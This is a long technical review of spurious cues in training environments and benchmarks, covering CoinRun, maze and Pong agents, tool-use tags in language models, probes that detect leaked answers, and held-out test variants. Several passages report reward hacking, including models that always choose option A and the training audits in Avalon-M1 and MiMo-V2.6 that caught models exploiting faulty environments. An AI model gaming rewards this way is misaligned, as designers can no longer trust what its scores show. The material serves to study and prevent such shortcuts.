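2. It changes w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases p + τh(p). The entropy h(p) is largest when p is ½, so τ stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable.
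3. If there is a second stage of training, the program repeats the process with the new goal, starting from the w that the first stage produced.

An outer loop adjusts S, τ and the starting value, 57 numbers in all, until the predictions fit the observed choices as well as possible. These numbers are the same for every agent, and only the training history differs.

Without a distractor, w stops changing when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so each goal ends its stage with a value of about 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching the goal. The goal's colour and shape share this value, so the shape gains less if the colour already has a high value. The table shows the values the fitted matrix gives if w starts at zero and each stage runs until w stops changing.

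| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The cross is worth more than twice as much when it comes first. The diamond keeps most of its value after the agent has moved on to the cross, as in the experiments. The same calculation predicts that, in a maze with a blue cross and a red diamond, the agent trained only on the red cross reaches the cross first in 49% of episodes, the diamond first in 31% and neither in 20%.

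Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food will learn little about a tone that is later presented with the light. The method resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of such conditioning.

### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Guessing equal probabilities gave an error of 0.368, and the model gave 0.151. No model that assigns each object one score per agent could have an error below 0.092, even with a separate score for every agent and object (7,152 numbers). The model closed about 79% of the gap between guessing and this limit. It identified the more popular object in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither.

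A harder test was to fit the model only to agents with one training stage and then predict agents with two. The error rose to 0.185, but a version that used only the last goal did much worse (0.264), so earlier training clearly matters. The order of the stages matters less on average, since a version that left it out did almost as well as the full model when fitted to all the data (0.153).

The model covers only features that somebody has listed. If the agents had relied on the brightness of one pixel, for example, none of the ten latent variables would have represented it. The experiments also left out position, so the fitted matrix can't predict whether a CoinRun agent will prefer the coin or the end wall.

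### Tags that trigger needless searches

Yang and colleagues studied preferences between cues in a language model that could search the web and run Python code. They trained the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 factual questions, which mostly call for a search, and 500 mathematics questions, which mostly call for code. In each run they added an irrelevant tag to all the questions of one type. They then gave the model new mathematics questions with and without the tag and compared how often it searched.

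| Tag on the factual training questions | Extra searches on DeepMath (percentage points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A source label that resembles a web index entry | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| An instruction to put the answer between markers | 21.7 | 9.5 |

DeepMath and GSM8K are sets of mathematics problems, and GSM8K is easier. In the most extreme case, the model's search rate on GSM8K was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. These needless searches weren't harmless, since accuracy on GSM8K was 81.6% with the answer-marker instruction and 93.4% without it. Needless searches are easy to overlook because the model can ignore the results and still answer correctly.

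Putting code-related tags on the mathematics questions didn't have the corresponding effect. The model ran hardly any more Python on tagged factual questions than after training without tags. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The model had learned when searching helps, so the tag could become associated with searching, but it had made no similar progress with Python.

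The code tags might also have been poor cues, so Yang and colleagues tested this by swapping the tags. Search-related tags on the mathematics questions still produced no clear increase in Python use. Code-related tags on the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points, so even for a tool the model had learned to use, the tag had much more effect when its meaning fitted the tool. The evidence that competence matters is weaker. The model learned only one of the two tools well, so something peculiar to web search could have produced the same pattern, and each condition had only one training run.

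The tag's effect also depended on how strongly training linked it to searching. With the answer-marker instruction, Yang and colleagues varied the share of tagged training questions that called for a search. At 100%, 90% and 80%, the tag raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7, 12.1 and 11.7 points. At 70% the increase was zero, and at 60% and 50% it was about 2 points or less.

The model picked up the cue even when a fifth of the tagged questions contradicted it. In the mazes with cheese usually in the corner, moving the cheese in about a tenth of the levels was enough to prevent the mouse from learning to rely on the corner. The two tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but the results probably differ because a mouse in the wrong corner gets no reward, while a model that searches unnecessarily still often gets one. The threshold was measured with only one tag, so a tag more strongly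 linked to searching might need even more counterexamples.

### Paying a judge to check each tool call

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose rewarding the choice of tool as well as the answer. During training, a second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges from the question and the tool call whether a competent model could have answered without that tool. A correct answer adds 1 to the reward, and each unnecessary call subtracts 0.5. This judgment does not require identifying the tag as a spurious cue.

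With this penalty, none of the three search-related tags raised searches on mathematics questions by more than 0.3 points. Accuracy on tagged GSM8K questions was about 92%, higher than in the runs without the penalty.

The penalty requires a lot of computation, because the judge had to check every tool call in 15,360 training attempts (30 batches of 64 questions, with eight attempts at each). The designer also has to trust the judge, since a model trained against its verdicts will learn its mistakes too. The published results for the penalty cover only mathematics, where the model should hardly ever search. A penalty that discouraged all searching would look just as good on these tests, so they don't show whether the model still searches when a factual question requires it.

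The method also requires somebody to know which decision to check. This is fairly obvious for a tool call. In CoinRun, a judge would need to know that the coin was the goal to tell whether each step to the right was necessary, and a designer who had thought of that could move the coin instead.

### Learning two goals and asking which is right

A designer can make an agent keep several goals instead of predicting which one it will adopt. Armstrong and colleagues built such an agent using a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation).

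The agent first trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward and mostly by moving right, and stored the images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training. It produced two candidate reward functions that both fitted the training levels, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

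The agent then showed a person one typical high-scoring image for each candidate, and the person picked the coin. The agent trained for 100,000 more steps in the new levels, with the chosen candidate as its only reward, and Armstrong and colleagues then tested it on 50,000 other levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% |
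| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE without human feedback, pursuing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

The ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall. It still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Some of its improvement may come from extra practice in levels with moved coins, which the ordinary agent did not get. A fairer comparison would have given the ordinary agent the same 100,000 steps with a reward for reaching the end.

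The method assumes that levels with moved coins are available before the agent has to perform, though they need no labels. If every level the agent could explore had its coin at the end, the two candidate goals would always match, leaving the person nothing to choose between. The method also assumes that the right goal is among the candidates and that a person can recognise it from an image.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) describes a later version, which trains a set of predictors to agree on the labelled data and disagree confidently on some of the new data. The disagreement has to be selective because the predictors might otherwise also disagree about ordinary levels, where the coin and the end of the level lead to the same prediction. A designer can use a few labels to pick one predictor, or treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

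### Agents that ask for help

An agent that notices something unfamiliar could hand control to an expert who knows the goal. In Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, a second agent served as the expert.

The researchers tested five rules for when to ask, all based on how uncertain the agent was about its next action. One rule was to ask whenever the most probable action had a probability below some threshold. They also tried an anomaly detector, a separate network that learns what training images look like and flags images that differ. They ran it on either the raw images or the agent's internal features.

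Every rule did better than never asking the expert for help. But asking at random moments did better than all five uncertainty rules and about as well as the anomaly detector. The earlier results showed that an uncertain agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Random requests were spread over the whole level, so the expert could often step in before the mistake.

The uncertainty rules assume that the agent becomes uncertain when the spurious cue and the intended goal separate, but an agent that has only learned to run right has no reason to be uncertain when it passes a coin. They also assume an available expert who already knows the right goal, and a designer who hasn't yet noticed the problem may struggle to provide one.

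*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help across 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a well-chosen frequency, was again among the strong methods. A helper trained on the test levels did much better in many environments, so better rules for asking exist. However, the CoinRun test changed the difficulty of the levels, not the position of the coin, so its results are more relevant to agents that lack skill in new levels than to agents that pursue the wrong goal.

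### Whether preferences carry over to other learners

The main objection to this research is that a preference found in a small network may not hold in other networks, or even in the same network after another training run. Brown and Young used one architecture, one learning algorithm and one random seed per agent. They acknowledge that the preference for shape probably reflects their type of image network. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents had chosen a yellow gem over a red line, which suggested a preference for color instead.

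Ramanauskas and Şimşek give the strongest evidence for the objection. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and then gave each a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many chose the line, and others chose the gem. Networks receive an image as separate red, green and blue grids, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. The researchers think an agent's choice depended on which of these grids it happened to use to find the line. Of the 512 agents they trained on a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who trained only a few agents would probably never see such a case.

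Results from language models are just as uneven. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A, much as the coin was always at the end of the level. After they shuffled the options, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, compared with 67% for the same model trained on shuffled options. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. But the larger 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

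Some of the models that followed the proxy and chose A could still do the mathematics, just as the CoinRun agent kept its skill. Qwen2.5-3B worked out the correct answer but then selected a wrong option on 66% of the test questions, according to a language-model judge.

The Qwen results seem to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that competence makes a model more vulnerable. The difference may depend on when the model becomes competent. A model that can already solve nearly every problem gets little extra reward from always choosing A, whereas a model still learning to search can learn to follow the tag at the same time. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B adopted the shortcut even though it does well on these problems when the options are shuffled in training.

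Some broader patterns seem to recur. Old preferences survived later training in the mazes, and Mishra and colleagues found something similar after 200 more steps of training with shuffled options. Some models recovered almost completely, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test that was not used in the training. The preference for A persisted even though it now reduced reward, at least on the mathematics questions. The test had only 50 questions, but the effect is large.

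Pretraining gives language models another source of preferences. A maze network starts from random numbers, so its preferences must come from its architecture, its training and chance. A language model has been trained on a lot of text in which references and searches go together, which would explain why a tag's meaning mattered so much. Experiments on untrained image networks can't reveal such associations.

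The safest course is therefore to measure preferences in the learner that the designer intends to use, over many random seeds. This is practical for Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, where one training run takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, but they consider it infeasible for the largest AI models. A designer of such a model would have to extrapolate from smaller ones. That would have been misleading in the Qwen2.5 family, where the smaller models took a shortcut that the larger ones mostly didn't.

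## Whether unlisted regularities can be found before training

A preference measured in one learner may not carry over to another, but the levels are the same for every learner, so designers can look for regularities in the levels themselves. Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can anticipate every feature that ought to vary. If they are right, the most dangerous cues will be ones that no one has listed. A test that finds such cues before training would remove much of that worry.

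### Guessing where the cheese is

One inexpensive test is a fitted probe, a simple predictor that a researcher trains on generated levels to measure how far their surface features give away the answer. It needs no agent and no reward. For a maze generator, the designer could proceed as follows:

1. Generate 20,000 mazes from different seeds. Suppose that each has 64 rooms in an 8 by 8 block, with walls between some of them.
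2. Erase the cheese from every maze and keep its room as the answer.
3. Train the probe on half of the mazes. Its input is the list of walls and the mouse's starting room, and its output is a probability for each of the 64 rooms.
4. Test it on the other half. Record how often its most probable room is the right one, and how much probability it gave to the right room.

The second measurement can be expressed in bits. If the probe gives the right room a probability p, its loss in that maze is −log₂ p. Spreading the probability evenly over 64 rooms costs log₂ 64 = 6 bits every time, so

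bits revealed = 6 − average loss

The table shows what the best possible probe would score on four imaginary generators.

| Where the generator puts the cheese | Right guesses | Average loss | Bits revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the top-right room | 100% | 0 | 6.00 |
| In the top-right room in 90% of mazes, otherwise in a random room | 90% | 1.05 | 4.95 |
| In a random one of the maze's ten dead ends | 10% | 3.32 | 2.68 |
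| In any room except the mouse's starting room | 1.6% | 5.98 | 0.02 |

A real probe will usually do worse than this, and an overconfident one can score below zero. A probe's score on new mazes is therefore a lower bound on what the walls and the starting room reveal, apart from sampling error. The 0.02 bits in the last row come from the one room that never contains the cheese, and are not a concern.

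The designer could run this test knowing only that the reward depends on the cheese, without suspecting the corner or dead ends. In that sense, an audit can find a cue that nobody had thought of.

### What counts as chance

The test depends on treating all 64 rooms as possible answers, which is easy to overlook. With the first generator, a probe that ignores its input and always answers "top right" is correct every time, as is the full probe. A researcher who compared the full probe only with this constant guess would find no improvement and might pass the generator. With the dead-end generator, a constant guess does little better than a guess spread evenly over the rooms, and the leak appears only when the probe uses the walls. A designer should therefore compare the probe with both the most common answer and a guess spread evenly over all possible answers.

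A fitted probe can find unsuspected relations between things the designer has thought of as variable, but not a constant that nobody has imagined changing. Before a probe can be compared with chance, someone has to list the possible answers. This is easy for cheese in a maze. In Shah and colleagues' restaurant-booking example, nobody would have listed "pandemic" and "no pandemic" as possible answers, so there would have been no chance level for a probe to beat.

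The designer can find the simplest constants without a probe, by measuring the position of every object in a few thousand finished levels and looking for positions that never change. This is safer than reading the generator's list of settings, because a generator that always puts the coin at the end may have no setting for the coin's position.

### Training on the test set

Researchers have used fitted probes mostly on collections of questions. The Test-set Stress-Test, by Brown and colleagues, is for benchmarks that ask models about images or videos. It measures how much more a model could answer without seeing the images or videos if it first learned the patterns in the benchmark itself, whereas an ordinary blind test measures only what the model can already answer without them.

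Some of the patterns are crude. In VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, more than half of the answers to counting questions are "2". CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and bookcases are never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention them.

The researchers use cross-validation. They divide the questions at random into five parts, train a probe on the text of four parts and score it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so every question gets a score from a probe that has not trained on it. The average score measures how much of the benchmark a model could answer without pictures, and each question's score shows how exploitable that question is.

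The main probe is a language model, Qwen2-7B, which receives the question and any answer options. Because the model already contains a good deal of knowledge about the world, Brown and colleagues subtract the score it gets before it is trained as a probe. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one.

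| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding. The two large gains are on the benchmarks built from question templates, which are the closest of the five to a level generator. The CV-Bench gain is less certain, since reruns ranged from about 13 to 18 points.

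MMMU, which tests specialist knowledge, shows why the subtraction is needed. GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, but the probe learned almost nothing from the other questions. Models seem to answer without the image by using what they already know, and changing the question templates would not prevent that.

MMStar's designers chose its questions to require vision. Before training, the blind model scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5), so the two would have looked equally sound in an ordinary blind test. Training then raised the model's score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. For a designer looking for unsuspected patterns, this is the best argument for fitting a probe instead of only testing a finished model. Fitting the probe took about 36 minutes on one high-end processor for VSI-Bench's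 5,130 questions.

### Finding out which feature gives the answer away

A designer can infer from a high score that there is a leak, but not where it is. Brown and colleagues therefore also use a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It trains in seconds on an ordinary processor, using features the researchers wrote by hand for each type of question, such as the object being asked about, the number of options, and the typical answer for that object in the other parts of the benchmark.

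The forest scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench, where guessing from the frequency of answers gives 34.0%, and 56.1% on CV-Bench, where chance is 41.8%. On questions about the size of an object in a video, the average size of that kind of object accounted for 96.8% of the total feature importance, and the other five features accounted for the rest. The forest scored 61.4% on these questions by giving each object its typical size.

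Dishwashers in the benchmark average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so estimating their size doesn't require the video. Ceiling lights average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm, and were much harder for the forest to predict. The designer can fix this by dropping the dishwashers or looking for objects that vary more in size within each category.

*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) applies a similar approach to benchmarks of human and machine-written text. Its probe uses 27 features that ignore the meaning of the words, such as sentence length and punctuation rate. The score from all the features together shows whether a shortcut exists, and the scores from single features show which ones contain it. But single-feature scores can miss cues that work only in combination.

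An audit can also leak the answer. A maze probe that received the length of the shortest path to the cheese, for example, would have information derived from the answer it is meant to predict. To check for such leaks, Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers in the test data and making sure that none of the features there change.

Questions about the same scene can share details as well. When Brown and colleagues kept each scene's questions in the same part of the data, the forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, while the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Mazes that a program makes by editing other mazes need the same precaution, because near-copies in the training and test halves would make a generator look worse than it is.

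### Throwing out the predictable cases

After scoring every question, a designer can delete the most predictable ones. In iterative bias pruning, a program removes the highest-scoring questions in batches and refits the probe after each batch. Refitting is necessary because every removal changes which remaining questions are predictable and can create new patterns.

Removing any questions from a benchmark changes its scores, so Brown and colleagues compared each method with removing the same number of questions at random. They looked at the gap between the scores, with and without the video, of a model trained on questions from the same templates.

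| What they removed from VSI-Bench | Share removed | Gap afterwards | Gap after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 12.4 | |
| Questions caught by hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 | 12.4 |
| Top-scoring questions within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Top-scoring questions within each answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 | 12.2 |

The hand-written filters worked best. They lowered the blind score from 44.7 to 32.0, while the score with video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7. Automatic pruning helped less, and hardly at all when it removed a fifth of the questions. On MMMU, where the probe had detected few exploitable patterns, pruning widened the gap from 6.7 to 7.5, which is within the range that random removal produced.

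These results are more encouraging for a person who reads the probe's output and decides what to change than for a program that prunes automatically. The two probes also disagreed about what to prune. Of the 200 questions that the language model would have removed first, only 68 were among the first 1,000 that the forest would have removed. Brown and colleagues did not rerun the stress test after applying the hand-written filters to the benchmark, so nobody knows what a new probe would find in the filtered version.

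*Judging by the Cover* (2026) measured surface cues in TruthfulQA before and after pruning the benchmark. TruthfulQA tests whether models can tell true answers from false ones, but many answers can be classified by surface features such as length, negation and hedging. A probe that used such features scored 0.71 on all 790 questions, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.53 on the 476 that remained after pruning. The lower score is limited evidence that the remaining questions are free of spurious cues, because the pruning used the same features and apparently aimed for a score of 0.53. A probe that used other features might still do well.

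For a level generator, pruning means discarding levels. It can't help when the cheese is in the corner of every maze, because any selection of those mazes has the same fault. If the cheese is elsewhere in a tenth of them, discarding eight of every nine corner mazes would raise that share to half. But changing the generator's rule is usually simpler if the designer can do so.

### New questions with the old patterns

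In the result most relevant to level generators, Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using scenes that were not in the benchmark, and trained a video model on them. The model's benchmark score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them.

The model had not trained on any of the benchmark's questions or scenes, so it can't have memorised them. It had learned patterns in the templates and in ordinary rooms that held for both the training questions and the benchmark's. The similar gains show that a model could get most of the improvement without the videos, though they don't prove that the model ignored the videos when it had them. After the hand-written filters had removed the most predictable questions, the gains were further apart, at 17.4 points with the videos and 11.7 without.

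Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, present a library of more than 100 generators that make problems for training language models. They argue that it removes concerns about memorisation because no two problems are identical. That may be right about individual problems, but a model can still learn whatever all the problems from one generator have in common. Two million different CoinRun levels, for example, all had the coin at the right.

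### Two generators and their safeguards

Some designers now check for such patterns before releasing a generator. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on generated Petri nets, which are diagrams of tokens that move between places according to fixed rules. The models answer questions about each net, such as whether the tokens can reach a state in which nothing can move. The researchers accept that every generator produces a particular kind of net, so a model might recognise how a net was built instead of working out how it behaves.

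They fitted linear models to simple counts, such as the numbers of places, connections and tokens, and used five-fold cross-validation to compare the models with trivial guesses.

| Question | Gain over a trivial guess (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Can the number of tokens grow without limit? | −3.83 |
| Can the net get stuck? | −4.83 |
| Is a given move impossible from the start? | +4.00 |
| Does a given move always remain possible later? | +2.50 |
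| How many states can the net reach in a given number of moves? | +0.08 |
| How many moves does it take to collect a given number of tokens? | +1.08 |

A leak would raise the score, so the losses show roughly how much these figures vary by chance. Since the largest loss is bigger than the largest gain, there is little sign of a leak. Koussios and colleagues also shuffle the numbering of places and moves, because the numbering could otherwise reveal the order in which the generator built the net.

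They conclude only that basic counts don't reveal the answers. The evidence supports nothing broader, because their probe received no information about how the parts of a net connect. Adding that information would make the probe's success harder to interpret, since a strong enough probe could then solve the problem properly. This can't happen in the maze audit, because the cheese is hidden and there is no legitimate way to work out where it is. When the input contains everything needed for the answer, a probe's success suggests a spurious cue only if the features it received shouldn't have been enough.

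*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on randomisation. Its generator, ScaleLogic, makes logic problems for training language models. Each problem lists facts and rules about people, followed by several candidate statements (usually four), only one of which can be proved. The generator builds a proof for every candidate, then breaks all but one of the proofs by removing or altering a randomly chosen fact or rule.

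To prevent shortcuts, the problem generator creates new five-letter words for every problem, reassigns the names, and shuffles the facts and the candidates. A logic-checking program confirmed the answers to 1,000 problems from each version of the task, but this doesn't show that working through the proofs is the only way to reach the correct answers.

The construction leaves a small regularity. In the simplest version, a proof of depth 12 consists of one fact and a chain of 12 rules, and the generator spoils it by removing one of these 13 sentences. One time in 13, that sentence is the last rule of the chain, the only one that mentions the candidate. A model can then reject the candidate without following any chain, unless an added distracting rule also mentions it. With four candidates, this would raise a guesser's score from 25% to about 27% at most. The effect hardly matters at this depth,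 but random choices can still leave a pattern, and a fitted probe is a good way to measure it.

### The features that a probe receives

Suppose the generator always puts the cheese in the dead end farthest from the mouse. The walls and the starting room then determine the cheese's location, so they contain all 6 bits of information about it. But a linear probe given only a list of walls would probably do badly, because which dead end is farthest depends on the layout of the whole maze. If the designer added each room's distance from the mouse to the input, the same probe would find the rule at once.

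A designer who thinks of adding that distance already half suspects the cue. Simple probes therefore require the designer to list every possible feature instead of every possible cue. Even so, a short list of features can expose many cues, including some that nobody had in mind. A large neural network that receives the whole maze needs no such list, but it needs more training. If it finds nothing, the designer can't be sure that a better network would also have failed.

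Brown and colleagues likewise describe a small gain from their own method as only a lower bound on what a model could learn. They add that no probe of this kind can detect a pattern involving the hidden input, so their method would miss the yellow line's colour and shape, as a restricted-input baseline does.

### Why a leak may not matter to the agent

A regularity can also be real without affecting what an agent learns. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) audits multiple-choice problems for training language models, in which the right option is the original wording of a passage and a language model wrote the wrong ones. It fits classifiers to five features that ignore meaning, including how often rare words occur and how much sentence length varies. If a classifier beats chance, the original wording can be identified by its style, but this doesn't show whether a model in training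 would use style to choose its answers.

Agents can learn to fetch the cheese even when the probe shows that the corner predicts its position well. The second generator in the maze table puts the cheese in the corner in 90% of mazes and so reveals 4.95 of the 6 bits. Yet in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner game, moving the cheese in about 10% of the mazes was enough for agents to learn to fetch it. Training responds to how much reward an agent loses by relying on the corner, which the probe does not measure.

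The bits also don't depend on how conspicuous a cue is to the learner, even though conspicuousness made a large difference in the dish game. The forest's importance scores have the same limitation. Brown and colleagues warn that these scores explain how the forest reaches its answers and may not explain how a video model does.

A fitted probe is therefore most useful for ranking possible problems. If the probe can predict the cheese's position from the walls, the designer can move the cheese more often or look at how agents behave. A designer who treated every bit of predictive information as a fault would spend a lot of effort on regularities that no agent would pursue.

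### What saliency maps add

Saliency maps, like the ones that highlighted Sonic's scoreboard, cover the whole image, so the designer doesn't seem to need to choose features. But they require a trained network, so they can help before the main training run only if the designer first trains a smaller agent to be discarded.

The maps can also mislead. Langosco and colleagues' map of the CoinRun critic highlighted the end wall, but the actor had learned to move right, and no patch of the image corresponds to moving right.

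Blurring one patch at a time, as Song and colleagues did, can also make a cue look less important than it is. If an agent can judge its progress in Sonic by either the clock or the clouds, it can still use one when the other is blurred. The output may also change simply because the blurred image is unlike anything in training.

Atrey and colleagues' advice to treat saliency maps as exploratory seems right here too. A map without bright patches in unexpected places is very little reason to trust the generator, but a bright patch on a scoreboard is a good reason to cover the scoreboard and train again.

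### Flaws that appeared only during training

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model in 147 environments that they had audited beforehand. During the run they still made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The faults included leaked answers, broken tasks and crashes, and the team first found many of the types by examining the model's attempts rather than by reading the code.

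They repeated the audit every one to three days. Among other signs, they looked for a large group of attempts with exactly the same score, which usually meant a fixed answer earned much of the reward. They recommend making sure that trivial policies, such as doing nothing or always giving the same answer, score close to zero. A level designer can run this check before training. CoinRun would fail it, because Armstrong and colleagues' script of rightward moves and jumps got more than half of the coins even when they were in random places.

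Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a longer search before training. A separate AI agent looked for ways to earn reward in the environments without doing the task. The developers closed the gaps it found and ran it again, repeating this for several rounds until the agent found no more. They still audited the model's attempts during training, because a changing policy may discover new shortcuts. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, not counting any cheating they failed to detect.

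Both accounts suggest that screening beforehand is worthwhile but incomplete, and that training exposes much of what the screening missed. Spurious cues are harder to catch by watching the learner. A model that exploits a faulty environment earns reward it shouldn't have, which can show up as an odd score or a strange series of actions. A CoinRun agent that only runs right earns its training reward legitimately, so auditors could watch every training episode without seeing anything wrong.

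## What a held-out variant of the generator can prove

A held-out variant is a changed version of the generator, kept out of training, in which a suspected cue no longer tracks reward. For example, to catch a CoinRun agent that only runs right, the designer has to build levels where running right doesn't earn the full reward. Koch and colleagues did this by moving the coin. These tests give the most direct evidence of what an agent has learned, but a low score can have causes other than reliance on the cue, and a high score is evidence only about the cue the designer tested.

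### Building a variant

A designer who suspects that a mouse runs to the corner instead of the cheese could test it like this:

1. Change one factor. Build each test maze from the same seed as an ordinary maze and move only the cheese. Then compare the two finished mazes, because generators use their random numbers in sequence. If the program picks the cheese's square before it builds the walls, one extra random number for the cheese can change all the walls.
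2. Keep the maze solvable. Compute the shortest path to the cheese and discard any maze that has none.
3. Put the cue and the goal in conflict. Keep only distinguishing levels, which means discarding mazes in which the cheese lies on a route to the corner.
4. Measure a base rate. Count how often a mouse that ignores the cheese gets it anyway, as Koch and colleagues did with invisible coins. Then train another mouse on the variant itself, to see how well this kind of learner can do there.

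The designer can then compute a share much like the one for restricted-input baselines:

share kept = (tested − indifferent) / (trained on the variant − indifferent)

If the tested mouse gets the cheese in 30% of the mazes, a mouse indifferent to cheese in 20%, and a mouse trained on the variant in 95%, the tested mouse has kept 13% of the possible advantage (10 of 75 percentage points). The designer should also record where the tested mouse went when it didn't get the cheese, to tell whether it had the wrong goal or had lost a skill.

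### Pong against a lazy opponent

In Atari's Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down the right side of the screen, and a computer opponent moves one on the left. The first side to reach 21 points wins, so the final margin runs from −21 to 21. The opponent follows a fixed rule, moving down when the ball is below its paddle and up when the ball is above. The height of its paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball, and an agent could aim by either one.

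Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, broke the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball in Pong. The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so they overwrote values in the running game's memory. In their "lazy enemy" version, the opponent's paddle returns the ball and then stays still until the agent hits it back. The ball behaves as before, so an agent that watches the ball should play just as well.

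A PPO agent trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 there and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. An agent trained against the lazy opponent scored 18.1, so the variant is winnable. Random play scored −20.1, so the ordinary agent kept about 20% of the possible advantage over random play. The few people who tried both versions did slightly better against the lazy opponent (−12.2) than in ordinary Pong (−13.7), but the agent was still about as good as they were against the lazy opponent.

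Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the test with six kinds of agent, all trained only on ordinary Pong.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the six agents' scores collapsed. IMPALA's may not have dropped at all, since the 95% intervals for its two scores overlap (7 to 11 and 1 to 10). C51 scored even lower than IMPALA in ordinary Pong and still collapsed, so IMPALA's modest score there is only weak evidence that it avoided the collapse because it had never learned to exploit the paddle.

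These scores show that most of the agents depended on the opponent's movement. They are weaker evidence that the agents aimed by its paddle, because a motionless paddle is also an unfamiliar sight and might have upset them for that reason. Hiding the opponent altogether, which earlier researchers had tried with the same result, has the same weakness. A more telling measurement would be where the agent's paddle is when the ball arrives. An agent that reads the opponent should end up near the height at which the opponent stopped, and the final score doesn't record that. (Saliency maps wouldn't have helped much. According to Delfosse and colleagues, they highlight the ball and both paddles, which suggests to an observer that the agent has understood the game.)

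Newer software makes it easier to separate the two explanations. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites 45 Atari games so that a researcher can change a rule with a few lines of code. Its version of Pong has a lazy opponent and one that moves at random. The random opponent keeps moving, but its height no longer indicates the ball's. If an agent failed against both, the paddle's stillness alone would be a poor explanation.

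JAXtari's Pong can also hold the score at zero, which would test whether an agent reads the score display. A designer should first check that the rewards and the end of the game don't depend on the same counter, or the variant would change much more than the display. JAXtari's developers warn that some of their modifications alter the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, and they recommend reporting results for these separately from results for changes in appearance.

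### Swapping the robot's instruction

Robot policies offer a similar case, because in some of LIBERO's suites the scene alone identifies the task. Researchers first tested this by leaving the instruction blank or corrupting it. That removes one cue, but the scene still identifies the right task, so the two never conflict. A policy that succeeds without its instruction might still follow one that contradicted the scene.

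Other variants change the scene or the request. In LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of the LIBERO benchmark, researchers moved the objects or asked for a different task, and models with 90% success on the standard tasks fell to 0.0%. *LIBERO-Plus* altered seven aspects of the tasks. Modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position cut success from 95% to below 30%, while changes to the wording lowered it by about 25 points.

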